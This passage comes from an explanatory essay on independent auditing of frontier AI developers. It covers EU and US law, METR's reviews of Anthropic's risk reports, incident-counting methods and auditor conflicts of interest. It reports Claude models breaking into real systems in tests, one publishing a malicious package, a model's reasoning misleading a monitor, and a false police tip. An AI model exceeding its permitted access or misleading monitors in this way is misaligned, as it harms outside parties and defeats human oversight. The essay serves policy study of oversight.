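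Auditors cannot examine every conversation with a model. Business customers can often get contracts under which the developer does not keep their conversations, and anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. An auditor can sample only what the company stores, so the certificate should state which uses the sample excludes.

### Legal powers to audit

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access through an API (the interface through which programs query a model) or by other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum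 fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but auditors it has not appointed have no right of access under this article.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. Depending on the risk, evaluators may need activations, reasoning text and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The exception for companies that find nobody is reasonable while there are few auditors, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

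For most high-risk systems, including recruitment and credit-scoring software, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

California's SB 53 does not require independent audits either. An earlier draft would have required them every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. Instead, developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its evaluation system and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

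California developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model breaking into another company's database without hurting anyone would probably not count.

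New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. In both California and New York, the deadline depends on when the developer finds the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report.

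Voluntary promises go further in some respects. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But a company that breaks a voluntary pledge does not face the penalties for breaking a law.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low".

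Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about would cause little expected harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in most situations without anyone having noticed. If a model were misaligned only in some situations, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It expresses these judgments in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so a reviewer has no number to check.

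Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

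METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, although much of Anthropic's argument depends on them.

METR also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is especially serious because, as with the attack campaigns that Kaur calibrates, a reassuring result is weak evidence if a dangerous model would usually produce it too. An auditor could therefore confirm every step of the company's work and still learn little about the risk.

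The internal report contained examples of monitoring failures that Anthropic left out of the public version. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such details could help people, or the models themselves, avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep them private. But without a reviewer who had seen the examples, readers of the public version would have overestimated the safeguards and been unable to correct the mistake.

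METR's agreement also goes out of date quickly. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, every more capable model needs a new assessment. The report covered models up to July, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 by the time METR published its review on 20 October.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May 2026, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. An auditor can reasonably believe a company's conclusion without believing that the company has shown it, and a certificate that recorded only "agrees" or "disagrees" would hide this difference.

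### Better access, with more redactions

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably during the autumn. In a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. In mid-October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The reviews METR published in November used much more non-public evidence than its earlier ones.

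| Subject and date of review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's research ability, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers, one staff interview, and ten business days of queries with visible reasoning | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it |
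| Automated AI research, November 2026 | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact it, but METR could disclose this |

The ten business days of queries in September were half of what the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations. METR ran only a few tests of its own, so the September summary was largely a review of Anthropic's evidence.

With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider would have found it hard to challenge Anthropic on this, because much of the evidence concerned the company's own research.

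Readers can't see most of that evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another qualified reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

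An earlier project had fewer redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, with the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but auditors who see more secrets will probably have more they can't publish. One remedy, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, is to give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then have a second auditor check the conclusions that the public has to take on trust.

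### Incidents that the developer has to find

An auditor of catastrophe risk wants a record of past incidents, but that record contains only those the developer has noticed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a faulty setup left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

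Anthropic had found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore made the record more complete before the investigators read it.

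The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing three incidents by the first total gives one in 47,000, and dividing four by the second gives about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often ordinary use causes harm, because all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards switched off.

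A search can also fail because a model's reasoning misleads the monitoring software. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. An auditor who counted only cases of misalignment would also have counted none of these incidents in July, when Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. After further study, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way.

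In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. Until Anthropic detected the tip, even an honest company count of such incidents would have omitted it.

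To estimate how many incidents a developer has missed, auditors can adapt a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 30 incidents, a second finds 40, and 20 appear in both. The second search found two-thirds of the incidents that the first one found, so it probably found about two-thirds of all incidents, which implies a total of about 60. The two searches found 50 different incidents, so about ten are missing. This works only if the searches are independent. If both use the same AI model to read the transcripts, they will probably miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

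An auditor could also plant fake incidents in the logs and measure how many the developer finds. Before relying on a record with no incidents, the auditor needs to know when each monitor was working. The ai.rud.is post notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

### Who pays the auditor?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing the work if they report bad news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, industrial plants normally hired the firms that measured their pollution, and many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. In an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), one group of plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were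 about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result.

Anthropic will pay one of its new evaluators itself, as AI developers usually do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

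Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be only about 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could afford to lose the contract. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern, because a critical report on Claude could hurt it. In December 2025, the two companies formed a group to help businesses adopt Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. METR did its September assessment without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access may still be reluctant to criticise that developer.

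Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The proposed body could withdraw a firm's accreditation for poor work.

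### Competence and liability

An independent auditor also has to be competent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the independence of outside evaluators and the science they rely on. Checking a harm rate mostly takes statistics and good graders, but a catastrophe estimate can also require biologists, hackers and people who understand how models are trained. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in consortia.

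Even a skilled team has too much evidence to read in full. If METR's six evaluators spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged, they would need almost 13 years of full-time work. They have to read only a sample or use AI to read most of the transcripts. If they used Claude, it might make the same mistake as the monitor that wrongly accepted Mythos 5's claims.

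Liability could also discourage good auditors. Investors can sometimes sue a financial auditor whose negligence cost them money. Few AI auditors could get insurance if they faced unlimited claims after a catastrophe, but they would have less reason to be careful if they faced none. Testers who ask a model for weapon instructions also risk breaking the developer's terms of use or even the law. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Signatories of the EU's Code promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet its conditions, such as following the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.

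### Developers' objections

Developers object that more access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Anthropic argues in its October announcement that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Even limited access can reveal more than a developer intends. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used output probabilities from OpenAI's public API to recover one complete layer from each of two older models, for less than $20. An auditor who wants output probabilities to estimate rare harms is asking for the same kind of data.

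This is a good reason to limit where auditors work and what they can copy, but a weaker reason to deny them access, because developers already trust many employees and contractors with the same information. It also doesn't apply to much of the evidence for output thresholds. For example, an auditor can report how many of 300,000 answers were harmful without revealing anything about how the developer trained the model.

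The cost of an audit also depends on the claim. At $10 per million tokens (word fragments), generating 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each costs about $3,000. Grading them costs more, but still very little for a company with billions in revenue. An audit of catastrophe risk takes months of work by specialists, and the company's staff have to answer their questions.

Delay may matter more to developers than the auditor's fee. Twenty business days is four weeks, during which a competitor might release its own model. Evaluators who work inside the company can start while the model is still in training, which leaves less to do at the end, though they would still have to test the finished version with its final safeguards.
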